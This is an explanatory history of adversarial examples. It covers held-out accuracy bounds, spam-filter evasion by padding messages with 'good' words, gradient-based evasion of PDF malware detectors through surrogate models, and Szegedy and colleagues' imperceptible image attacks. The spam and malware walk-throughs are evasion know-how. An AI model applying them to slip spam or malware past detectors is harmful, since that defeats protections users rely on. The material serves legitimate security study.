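# How the discovery of adversarial examples ended trust in test accuracy as proof of reliability

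## What a test score measures and what it leaves out

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, which use photographs, a classifier recognises the original but puts the altered copy in an unrelated category, even though a person sees no difference between the two. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and could make them for every network they studied, including networks with excellent test scores.

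That last detail is why the finding mattered beyond image recognition. The usual evidence that a model works was, and largely still is, its accuracy on test data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks, public tests that rank models by such scores, as the dominant way of evaluating machine-learning models, and notes that researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best earlier score. People drew the wrong conclusions from the scores of the networks that failed in 2013, although the scores themselves were calculated correctly.

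### From an image to a label

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, uses grids of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. A colour image takes three numbers per pixel. The classifier is a function f, and f(x) is the label it gives to the list of numbers x. A change to the image is another list of the same length, r, and the altered image is x + r.

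Most of the classifiers relevant here are neural networks. A neural network multiplies numbers by adjustable weights, adds them up, passes the sums through a non-linear function, and repeats these steps many times. It ends with a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. The weights come from training, which starts with random values, runs labelled images through the network, and computes a loss, a number that is large when the correct label gets a low score. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

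The adjustment relies on the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each adjustable number increases. Suppose there are two such numbers and the gradient is (3, −2). Raising the first by 0.01 adds about 0.03 to the loss, and lowering the second by 0.01 adds about 0.02. Lowering the first and raising the second by 0.01 each instead cuts the loss by about 0.05. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in this way to reduce the loss. The gradient can also be computed for the pixels while the weights stay fixed, and it then shows which way to change each pixel to make the network's answer worse.

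### Why the test images stay out of training

"High accuracy on the training set means nothing," according to *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, because a program can memorise its training images and look up the labels. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of the nearest-neighbour method, which labels an image by finding the most similar training image and copying its label. Provided no two identical images carry different labels, its error on the training images is zero, even if the labels were assigned at random, because the closest match to any training image is that image itself.

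So researchers train on one part of their data and compute the score on the rest, the held-out test set. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Seldin explains why it works. Replacing a test image with a fresh one from the same source leaves the trained model unchanged, because training never used that image, whereas replacing a training image may change the model. Test images are therefore interchangeable with new images from the same source, and the error on them is an unbiased estimate of the error on new images. One test may overestimate or underestimate that error, but the estimates are right on average. Lecture slides by ML Foundations (2021) note that there is nothing special about the 100,000 test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled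 photographs, and that a classifier should do about equally well on new data from the same source.

"From the same source" is an important condition. Formally, it assumes that test inputs and deployment inputs are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. This is like drawing every test image, and every image the model receives in use, blindly from one enormous urn of labelled images, with no draw affecting the next.

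Seldin writes that this assumption "is behind everything discussed so far" in his book, and he describes two ways it can fail. The draws may depend on one another, in which case the test error may approach the true error slowly or never. Or the deployment inputs may come from a different distribution, in which case the test estimates the wrong quantity. The difference sometimes comes from the model's own use, as when engineers reroute traffic because of a forecast of congestion on a network link and so make the forecast wrong, and sometimes from an opponent, as when spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter. An input that someone picks because the model fails on it violates the assumption, because it is not a blind draw from any distribution.

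### What 10,000 test images guarantee

Where the assumption holds, it buys a strong guarantee. Write e for the model's true error rate over the whole distribution and ê for the share of n test images that it gets wrong. Each test image then behaves like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability e, and the question is how far the observed share can stray from the coin's bias. Wassily Hoeffding answered it in 1963 with an inequality that now carries his name:

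P(|ê − e| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable risk of being misled, and solving for t gives a margin of t = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). This is the margin in the hold-out bound of *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021). For 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, t = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136. With 95% confidence, the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true average error.

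The formula does not include the number of pixels, the size of the network, or anything about how training went. The test set can also be fairly small. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) calculates that a margin of 10 points at 95% confidence takes 185 examples, and a margin of 1 point at 99% takes 26,492. A good classifier's score is more precise than these margins imply, because Hoeffding's bound becomes very loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, as *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out. If a model errs on 1% of inputs, the standard deviation of its score on 10,000 images is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about a tenth of a percentage point.

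Researchers knew well that this calculation holds only for a model chosen without using the test set. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, warns that the smallest test error among many models will understate the chosen model's true error, sometimes substantially. The effect is modest for a list of M models fixed in advance. Seldin's version of the bound multiplies the risk of exceeding a given margin by M, and with a million models and 10,000 images the margin is still only about 2.9 points. The guarantee breaks down when people design each new model after seeing how the last one scored, as they do on public benchmarks. Seldin thinks many popular datasets are "heavily overfitted" for this reason, while *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests that the bleakest theoretical results are too conservative for practice.

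Reusing a test set can make the estimate of average error too low. This problem is separate from adversarial examples, which can exist even when the test set is new, very large and drawn from exactly the right source.

### Average error and worst-case error

The quantity that held-out testing estimates is the average error,

P(f(x) ≠ y),

the probability that the classifier's answer differs from the correct label y for a random draw of an image and its label. Held-out test accuracy, or clean accuracy, is the share of correct answers in the test, so it estimates one minus this number.

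The quantity that matters against an opponent is a different one. Fix a perturbation budget ε (epsilon), the largest change that an attacker may make. The worst-case error, or robust error, is

P(some r with size ≤ ε gives f(x + r) ≠ y).

An image now counts as an error if any permitted change makes the classifier wrong, even if it classifies the original correctly. "Worst case" applies only to the change, r. The images are still drawn at random, so the worst-case error is still a share of them. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021), the attacker chooses the change after seeing the model and the test image. Since r = 0 is always within the budget, worst-case error can never be smaller than average error. The paper calls the gap between them boundary risk.

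Two measures of the size of a change to an image are in common use. The L2 norm is the change's straight-line length, calculated by squaring the change at every pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root. The L-infinity norm is the largest change at any single pixel. In an image of four pixels, adding 0.1 to each gives an L2 norm of √0.04 = 0.2 and an L-infinity norm of 0.1. Adding 0.2 to only one pixel gives 0.2 on both measures.

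On a 784-pixel digit the norms can rank changes in opposite orders. A shift of 0.1 at every pixel has an L2 norm of 2.8 and an L-infinity norm of 0.1; turning a single pixel from black to white scores 1 on both. The lone pixel is the smaller change by L2 and the larger, by a factor of ten, by L-infinity. A budget therefore has no meaning until one names the norm. (Some papers, Szegedy and colleagues' among them, divide the L2 norm by the square root of the number of pixels, which turns the 2.8 back into 0.1.)

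The definition also assumes that a change within the budget does not change the correct answer, because it compares f(x + r) with the label of the original image. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) does the same. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) instead defines an error as a wrong answer about the altered input itself. The two definitions agree when the change is too small to affect what a person sees, but differ once the budget is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8.

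Hoeffding's inequality would also apply to a test of worst-case error, since each image either has a harmful r or does not, and 10,000 images would again give a margin of 1.4 points. But it is hard to determine whether even one image has a harmful r. If each of the 784 pixels may only go up by ε, go down by ε or stay the same, a single digit has 3^784 altered versions, roughly a 1 followed by 374 zeros. Nobody can try them all, so testers search for a harmful change, commonly using the gradient as a guide. Finding one proves that the image belongs among the errors, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Testing with known attacks therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack.

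### A classifier with a perfect test score and errors everywhere

A one-dimensional example shows how much the two kinds of error can differ. Let each input be a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and let the correct label always be "A". The classifier outputs "A" except on 1,000 strips, each 10⁻⁹ wide, where it outputs "B". The centres of the strips are 10⁻³ apart, at 0.0005, 0.0015 and so on up to 0.9995.

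The strips together cover 1,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶ of the line, so the average error is one in a million. The classifier gets a perfect score on a test of 10,000 random inputs with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 0.99. Given that score, Hoeffding's inequality puts its average error below about 1.4% with 95% confidence, which is true but very cautious.

Yet every input lies within 0.0005 of a strip, so with a budget of 0.0005 the worst-case error is 100%. With a smaller budget ε, only inputs within ε of a strip can be moved into it, and the worst-case error is 1,000 × (2ε + 10⁻⁹). This is about 20% at ε = 0.0001 and one in a million at ε = 0.

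Random noise would not expose the problem either. A tester who changes an input by a random amount of up to 0.0005 in either direction again has a one in a million chance of landing in a strip, while someone who knows where the strips are needs only one try.

Suppose a second classifier has all its error in one strip, 10⁻⁶ wide, around the middle of the line. Its average error and its chance of a perfect test are the same as the first classifier's. At a budget of 0.0005, its worst-case error is about 0.1%, compared with 100% for the first. A larger test set would not make their scores differ, because the score depends only on the total width of the strips. The worst-case error depends on where the strips lie.

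This example shows what is possible, but real networks may behave differently. The strips are evenly spaced because the example required it, and the arithmetic doesn't imply that training would distribute a network's errors that way. Finding where a trained network's errors lie requires experiments.

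## Evidence of reliability and early warnings before 2013

By the end of 2012, vision researchers had several reasons to think that neural networks had learned to recognise objects, the most influential being a score on ImageNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network with 60 million weights to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its first answer was wrong on 37.5% of the test photographs, and the correct label was missing from its top five answers on 17.0%. (The conference's abstract page gives 39.7% and 18.9%.) A variant of the network, now known as AlexNet, won that year's ImageNet competition with a top-five error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

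Networks had already surpassed people on an easier task. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) averaged the outputs of several networks and reported that the combination outperformed humans "by a factor of two" on a traffic-sign benchmark, misreading 0.54% of the signs compared with 1.16% for the human volunteers. They also called their networks biologically plausible, with roughly as many layers as mammals have between the retina and the visual cortex.

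The factor of two is an average over all signs. *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks* (2015) reports that the networks scored 99.47% on speed limit signs, compared with 98.32% for humans. But humans did slightly better on danger signs (99.21% against 99.07%), and they made no errors on two other groups of signs, where the networks made a few.

Researchers had evidence of reliability besides test scores. They trained networks on altered copies of each image so that the label would not depend on exactly where the object was in the frame. Krizhevsky and colleagues used shifted crops and mirror images, and Cireşan and colleagues made five modified versions of each traffic sign, using changes such as shifts and rotations. A shift can greatly change an image's pixel values. For example, moving a photograph of a striped shirt sideways by the width of one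 stripe turns most of the light pixels dark and most of the dark ones light.

Another reliability check is to add random noise to an image's pixels. Passing this check shows that harmful changes are rare, but not that there are none.

Researchers also examined single units inside the networks. A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to the result. The weights of a unit in the first layer form a small picture, and in AlexNet many of these pictures show edges at various angles or blobs of colour. For a deeper unit, researchers collected the images that gave it the highest output and looked for a common subject. If all of them showed flowers, the obvious conclusion was that the unit detected flowers.

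Trusting a network on this evidence meant making a usually unstated assumption that its answer will stay the same if a change to an image is too small for a person to notice. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, refer to a "smoothness assumption", under which inputs that lie close together should also lie close together in the network's internal representation. Nobody had chosen the shifts or noise in these tests to make the network fail. The assumption must still have seemed safe, because a network that gave the right label after a shift, which alters thousands of pixels by large amounts, could be expected to give it after a change of one grey level.

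### How chosen words defeat a spam filter

Spam filters faced opponents who did choose their changes that way. In the early 2000s the standard tool was the Bayesian filter, which learns from examples how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. In *So Far, So Good*, the programmer Paul Graham (2003) reported a filtering rate of over 99.7% for his own mail and judged that the filters were winning. Yerazunis (2004), in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, treated the last tenth of a percent as the remaining problem. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, recalled that most people in the field had expected these filters to end the contest with spammers because the filters could learn.

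Graham had also noted that there are only two ways past such a filter: more good words or fewer bad ones. The arithmetic shows why. A simple Bayesian filter gives each word in a message a contribution,

ln(share of spam containing the word / share of legitimate mail containing the word),

and adds the contributions up. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and one ignores the small effect of absent words, the filter blocks a message whose total is above zero. Take five words with invented frequencies:

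| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 20% | 1% | +3.0 |
| pills | 8% | 0.2% | +3.7 |
| agenda | 0.2% | 4% | −3.0 |
| meeting | 1% | 10% | −2.3 |
| thanks | 4% | 20% | −1.6 |

1. A message with the words "cheap pills" scores 3.0 + 3.7 = 6.7, and the filter blocks it.
2. The spammer appends "agenda", the word with the most negative contribution, and the total falls to 3.7.
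3. Adding "meeting" brings it to 1.4.
4. Adding "thanks" brings it to −0.2, and the filter delivers the message.

The advertisement remains readable after the good words are added. The attack works because the filter is linear, meaning that it adds up a fixed weight for each word regardless of the words around it. Enough good words can therefore outweigh any fixed number of bad ones. The filter may still have nearly perfect accuracy on held-out mail, because ordinary spam about cheap pills seldom contains words like "agenda".

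A spammer who does not know the contributions has to discover them. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, demonstrated one method at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, where Yerazunis also discussed the 99.9% plateau. According to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time adding a fixed number of random words. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which gradually learned the best words to add. The method was an attack because he recorded the rare successes and learned from them; the random words alone were the textual equivalent of random noise.

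Programmers pointed out the result's limits within weeks. The words that worked included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *spam classification breaker* guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Such words would not help against anyone else's filter, which the contributor saw as a reason personal filters are hard to beat. The method also requires feedback. Tim Peters, quoted in Becker (2004), explained that a spammer without access to the victim's mail must send thousands of messages and note which ones the filter caught. This makes a weakness laborious to find but does not suggest that none exists.

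### From tricks to theory

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled the contest as a mathematical game. Each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, and getting the message past the filter has a value. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the filter's total below its threshold. Dalvi and colleagues called the result the message's "minimum cost camouflage". The spammer makes the changes only if they cost less than delivery is worth, and so will not, for instance, rewrite an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything. Finding the minimum cost camouflage exactly is as hard as the knapsack problem, a classic puzzle of packing the most value into a limited space, but Dalvi and colleagues gave an algorithm that approximates it to any desired precision in reasonable time.

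Dalvi and colleagues also distinguished a spammer's changes from ordinary drift in the data. Existing methods for drifting data allowed for change over time, but not for change that depends on the classifier. A spammer changes messages in response to the filter, so a test set collected before the filter goes into use cannot contain those changes. Dalvi and colleagues derived a filter that anticipates the spammer's camouflage, and in their spam experiments it could greatly outperform one trained in the usual way.

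Their spammer knows everything about the filter. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and asked what an attacker could work out from the outside, a task they named adversarial classifier reverse engineering. With a linear filter it is easy to see how this could work. Suppose the attacker has a message that the filter only just blocks. If he adds one word and the message gets through, the word has a negative contribution, and he can test other words on the same message. Lowd and Meek measured the attacker's cost as

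a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵃ is the message the attacker would ideally send, x is the one he sends instead, and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. With all prices equal to 1, this is simply the total amount of change.

In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues classified the possible attacks on machine learning in a paper titled *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* They separated attacks that tamper with the training data from those that alter only the inputs to a finished classifier. They also separated attacks meant to get a harmful input past the system from those meant to make it useless for its legitimate users. This scheme already covers adversarial examples, which security researchers class as evasion attacks.

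In 2006, spammers began putting their text into attached images, where word-based filters could not read it. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added random noise to the images to defeat it. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) describe the episode as one round in a long arms race. They trace the underlying problem to the assumption that training and test data come from the same source, which held-out testing also relies on.

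### Gradient descent against a malware detector

All these attacks exploited the fact that the word filters were linear, meaning that they simply added up the weights of the words. By 2013 some security researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be harder to fool, and one experiment supported the idea. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a non-linear detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it with the most aggressive strategy they could conceive. The attack succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files. They had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the non-linear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli object that the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was little evidence that the detector would withstand an attack designed for a non-linear one.

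The two groups then worked on such an attack together. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, presented it in September 2013 in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They first specify what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The classifier computes a score g(x), which is positive for inputs it labels malicious and negative for inputs it labels legitimate. The attacker starts from one malicious input x⁰ and tries to make its score as low as possible, because the defender could undo an attack that barely crosses zero by moving the threshold slightly. The attacker cannot change the training data and may move the input no further than a distance d_max, which serves as the perturbation budget ε.

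The attacker may have perfect or limited knowledge of the target classifier. With perfect knowledge, he has the trained classifier itself, as in what is now called a white-box attack. With limited knowledge, he knows the type of classifier and the features it uses, but has neither its weights nor its training data. He then collects his own examples, submits them to the target, and uses its outputs as labels to train a substitute, which Biggio and colleagues call the surrogate classifier. He computes his changes on the surrogate and hopes that they also fool the target.

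The attack uses the gradient of g with respect to the input, the same tool that the previous section described for pixels. In the simplest version:

1. Compute the gradient of g at the current input.
2. Move the input a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest.
3. If the input is now further than d_max from x⁰, bring it back to the edge of the permitted region.
4. Repeat until a step no longer lowers the score appreciably.

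This can fail for a reason specific to non-linear classifiers. Training constrains g only where there are training examples. Elsewhere g may be almost flat, or may have a dip whose bottom is still above zero, and an attacker who always moves downhill gets stuck there. Biggio and colleagues therefore replaced g with

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n known legitimate examples xᵢ. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ and shrinks with distance, h sets how quickly it shrinks, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. The sum estimates how densely legitimate examples surround x, so lowering F moves the input towards regions where legitimate examples are common and the classifier's score is likely to be negative. They call this term the mimicry component. It makes the route longer, because the attacker no longer takes the steepest path on g, but it can lead the attacker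 out of a flat region.

They first illustrated the method on MNIST digits, with a linear support vector machine that separated 3s from 7s. A support vector machine places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. They trained this one on only 100 images and tried to make it classify a 3 as a 7. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 255. That is enough to turn about 20 black pixels white, or to change each of the 784 pixels by about 6 levels. Without the mimicry term, the altered digit only weakly resembled a 7, yet the classifier reliably labelled it as one. With λ = 10, the digit became a visible mixture of a 3 and a 7. The demonstration used a single image, so it gives no success rate.

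The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords appeared in a file. Removing content from a PDF can break it, whereas adding content is easy, so Biggio and colleagues allowed the attacker only to add keywords, up to a limit that they varied from test to test and that never exceeded 50. They randomly split the files into 500 for training and 500 for testing, repeated this five times and averaged the results. At each limit, they measured the share of malicious files that each detector missed when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate files.

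The detectors classified almost every file correctly in the ordinary test, with no keywords added, but adding 5 to 10 keywords got the attack past the linear support vector machine almost every time. As with good words in spam, the attack raised the count of the keyword with the most favourable weight to its cap of 100, then moved on to the next. The first keyword was usually "/Linearized", which occurs mainly in legitimate files.

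A non-linear support vector machine withstood the attack somewhat longer. The neural networks, which had a single hidden layer, at first looked much safer than either support vector machine because the formula for their gradient contains the factor g(1 − g), where g is the network's output before the threshold, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a file that the network scores at 0.9999, this factor is about 0.0001, so a step hardly changes the score and the search stops almost at once. Adding the mimicry term gave the search a direction to follow, and far more of the attacks on the networks succeeded. The attack without this term had failed because it could not find the harmful changes, although they existed.

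The detectors were little safer when the attacker had limited knowledge of them. Without the mimicry term, an attacker who trained a surrogate on 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the target, succeeded almost as often as one with perfect knowledge. This is an early case of transfer, though a fairly easy one, because the surrogate was the same type of classifier as its target.

Biggio and colleagues wrote at the start of their paper that "classical performance evaluation techniques are not suitable to reliably assess the security" of learning algorithms. They instead plotted the detector's errors against how much the attacker could change the input. The ordinary test score is only the first point on that curve, where the attacker changes nothing.

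### Who was first

Szegedy and colleagues released their paper on image networks in December 2013, three months after the September paper. Biggio and Roli complain that many later authors date the whole field of adversarial machine learning from that work and its publication in 2014, which they call the "primary misconception" about the subject. Both co-wrote the September paper and so have an interest in the matter, but the dates support them. Researchers had published evasion attacks on spam filters since 2004, and the September paper already had an attack that follows the gradient of a neural network and works through a substitute model. Serban, Poll and Visser, who have no such stake, agree in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) that the field existed long before and that recent papers on deep networks "seem unaware" of it.

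The vision result was new in that people could not see the changes. The altered photograph, made with an optimisation method called L-BFGS, looked the same as the original, whereas anyone can see ten extra words in a spam email. Serban and colleagues point to the size of the changes, writing that the early security work had not yet adopted the notion of a minimal perturbation. That is not quite right, since the minimum cost camouflage of Dalvi and colleagues is the change that flips the classifier's verdict at the lowest cost to the spammer, though that cost does not measure how visible the change is to a person.

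Biggio and Roli grant that this was a surprise. By their account, Szegedy and colleagues were trying to visualise what a network had learned, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change noticeably, but the differences were almost imperceptible. Biggio and Roli think security tests should not focus on tiny changes, because a real attacker will change the input as much as he can to get a confident wrong answer. That is a fair criticism of tests of how well a detector withstands attack, but it matters less when asking whether a network has learned to recognise objects, because there the small size of the changes was the important part. Many people supposed that image networks had learned what objects look like, and errors caused by such small changes challenged that belief. The failure of Bayesian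 filters on padded spam had not challenged a similar belief, because nobody supposed that the filters understood email.

Serban and colleagues add that earlier researchers mostly attacked security systems, such as spam and virus detectors, while later researchers asked whether any application of machine learning was safe from attack. On the evidence, security researchers were the first to study evasion and to develop most of the methods, while vision researchers were the first to show that deep networks fail on changes a person can barely see.

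### Why the warnings stayed in security

One fairly well-documented reason is that the two groups were asking different questions. Biggio and colleagues wanted to know how an attacker would get past a detector, while Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know what a network had learned. Researchers studying what networks learn had no obvious reason to read work on spam.

Separate venues only partly explain why machine learning researchers overlooked these warnings, which were available to anyone in the field who looked for them. Security researchers had their own meetings, including an annual workshop on artificial intelligence and security, but they also held a workshop on adversarial environments at NIPS in 2007, five years before Krizhevsky and colleagues presented AlexNet at the same conference. The journal *Machine Learning* published a special issue on the subject in 2010.

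Other explanations are conjecture. The early attacks worked on linear filters that counted words, so vision researchers could have blamed the filters' simplicity and expected a deep network to do better. Even some security researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would resist evasion, as Šrndić and Laskov's PDF experiment shows, but there is no comparable record of vision researchers reasoning this way. The lack of an opponent probably mattered too, because spam filter designers soon saw spam that evaded their filters, while nobody was trying to fool an ImageNet classifier.

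The attack in the September 2013 paper also defeated neural networks, which might have answered the point about linear filters. But the paper came too late to serve as a warning, and Biggio and Roli themselves describe the two findings as a parallel discovery.

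## The discovery, 2011 to 2013

Szegedy said in an interview with the data-labeling company Scale AI that he found the effect in 2011 and left it "lying in my drawer" for more than a year, perhaps almost two. He and his manager had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he says he was too lazy to write it. Wojciech Zaremba then suggested combining the finding with other people's results in a joint paper on odd properties of networks. Some of the others dropped out because their results were not interesting enough, so the paper ended up mostly about adversarial examples.

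The 2011 date comes from Szegedy's memory. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) writes that his earliest record of the work is a 2012 email from Yoshua Bengio, which shows that other researchers knew of it at least a year before publication. Goodfellow also says that he coined the term "adversarial examples" while co-writing the 2013 paper.

Szegedy then worked at Google on a team of four. Its manager, Drago Anguelov, recalls in Weights & Biases' interview *Drago Anguelov* that Szegedy and Dumitru Erhan were experimenting with deep learning while the other two used older methods. Chadha's lecture notes *What are adversarial examples?* (2020) agree with Biggio and Roli about how Szegedy came across the effect. The notes add that he used the gradient to turn a picture of one object into another step by step, and that anyone who saw how little the picture changed would suspect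 a bug.

Szegedy and colleagues posted the paper online on 21 December 2013 and presented it as a poster at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2014. Ten years later, ICLR named it runner-up for the conference's first Test of Time Award and said it had "helped spawn the area of adversarial attacks".

### Units and random mixtures of units

The paper's less famous result challenged the practice of judging what a unit detects by looking at the images that give it its highest output. Szegedy and colleagues applied this method to random mixtures of units. They gave every unit in a layer a random weight, added up the weighted outputs, and collected the images with the highest totals. These images also had a subject in common. In AlexNet, one unit's top images showed white flowers, and one random mixture's showed white dogs. If a random mixture looks as meaningful as a single unit, the white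 flowers are weak evidence that training dedicated that unit to detecting flowers.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that the pictures showed much about either. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), he objected that people are very good at finding a theme in random collections, and cited an experiment in which people decided that a list of random words was "related to motel service". His objection applies to the original practice of inspecting single units as much as to the new test.

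### The search for the smallest change

The main result begins with an optimisation problem. Take an image x and choose a wrong label l. The task is to find the change r that has

the smallest ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 norm of the change, so the solution is the closest image to x that the network labels as l. Finding it exactly is hard, because the label is all or nothing: a small step usually leaves it the same, so the label itself gives no hint of which way to go. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the requirement on the label with the loss, which varies smoothly, and minimised

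c|r| + loss(x + r, l).

The loss is large while the network gives the wrong label l a low score. The number c sets how heavily the size of the change counts against it. The search then goes as follows:

1. Fix a value of c and start from the original image.
2. Lower the total with L-BFGS, a method that follows the gradient but also uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the slope is changing, and so can take longer steps. The "box-constrained" version keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.
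3. Check whether the network now outputs l.
4. Try other values of c, and keep the smallest change that works.

(The paper says that the search looks for the smallest c that works. In the formula as printed, a larger c gives a smaller change, so the search has to look for the largest.)

This procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips where the search could get stuck. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the search may return a larger change than necessary. The distortions the paper reports for networks are therefore upper limits on the smallest change needed, and the networks may have been more fragile than the figures suggest.

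Szegedy and colleagues tried the method on AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet photographs, and on much smaller models for MNIST digits. They also tried it on QuocNet, which had about a billion weights and had learned from some 10 million unlabeled YouTube images, after adding a classifier that separated cars from everything else. For every image they tried, they found an altered copy that looked almost the same but that the network misclassified.

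For AlexNet, the researchers used "ostrich" as the target. The paper shows a randomly chosen set of photographs beside their altered copies, and AlexNet labelled every copy an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 photographs, measured as the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, was 0.0065, or less than two levels on the scale of 0 to 255. The paper shows the differences magnified tenfold to make them visible.

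### Adversarial changes and random noise on digits

The digits needed larger changes, of about 0.06, or 15 levels out of 255, which is nearly ten times the distortion of the photographs. Tanay and Griffin (2016) later objected, in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, that changes which fool simple digit classifiers are easy to see. The claim that people cannot see the changes therefore rests mainly on the photographs. The digits are useful for measurement because researchers can quickly train and attack several versions of a small model.

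When Szegedy and colleagues altered digits by about 0.06 with their adversarial method, accuracy fell to 0%. When they instead added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than 15 times as large, accuracy was still 51%, although a person could hardly read the digits.

The smaller change can do more harm because of its direction. A digit is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves the point about √784 = 28, but in a random direction, so it typically moves the point only about 1 along any particular line chosen beforehand. The adversarial change moves the point just 0.06 × 28 ≈ 1.7, but entirely along a line that leads to an error.

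Noise of the same size as the adversarial change, 0.06, typically moves the point 0.06 along the harmful line, and the error is 1.7 away. To get there, the noise would have to land 28 standard deviations from its average, which has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷². *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) makes this argument for images of any size. With d pixel values, the noise has to land √d standard deviations out, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially as d grows. The calculation treats the network as roughly linear near the image and considers a single line, so it is not a proof, but it suggests why a network could pass every noise test that anyone was likely to run.

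### Test error and the distortion needed to cause errors

The paper gives the following figures for six models that recognize digits. Three are linear classifiers that differ only in how strongly training penalizes large weights. Two are neural networks with two hidden layers. The last is a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input from an internal code. Distortion is the average change to an image needed to make the model wrong on every training image.

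| Model | Test error | Distortion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear, strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, 100 units per hidden layer | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, 200 units per hidden layer | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Of the three linear models, the one with the highest test error took the most distortion to fool, more than twice as much as the one with the lowest. Someone choosing among them by held-out accuracy would have picked the model that was easiest to fool.

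To have this effect, the strong penalty must have changed the relative sizes of the weights as well as shrinking them, so that the model relied on different pixels. For a linear model, the distance from an image to the boundary between two labels is the difference between the labels' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. Halving every weight and constant term halves both numbers, so the distance stays the same.

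The other three models do not continue the pattern. Both neural networks made far fewer test errors than any linear model, yet needed about the same distortion as the most accurate linear model, and the autoencoder needed more. The comparison may overstate the distortion these three models needed. A linear classifier's loss is convex, so the search should find the smallest change that fools it, but for the other models it may find a larger change than necessary. The figures show that a better test score did not mean a model was harder to fool, but six models are too few to establish a general rule, and researchers later argued at length over whether accuracy and robustness conflict.

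### Transfer between networks

To test whether a network's weak points were accidents of its random starting weights, Szegedy and colleagues showed the images they had altered for one digit model to the other five. Images altered for the network with 200 units per layer fooled the network with 100 units per layer 20.3% of the time, and images altered for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Both networks classified all of their unaltered training images correctly, and random noise of 0.1, larger than either adversarial distortion, caused no errors in either.

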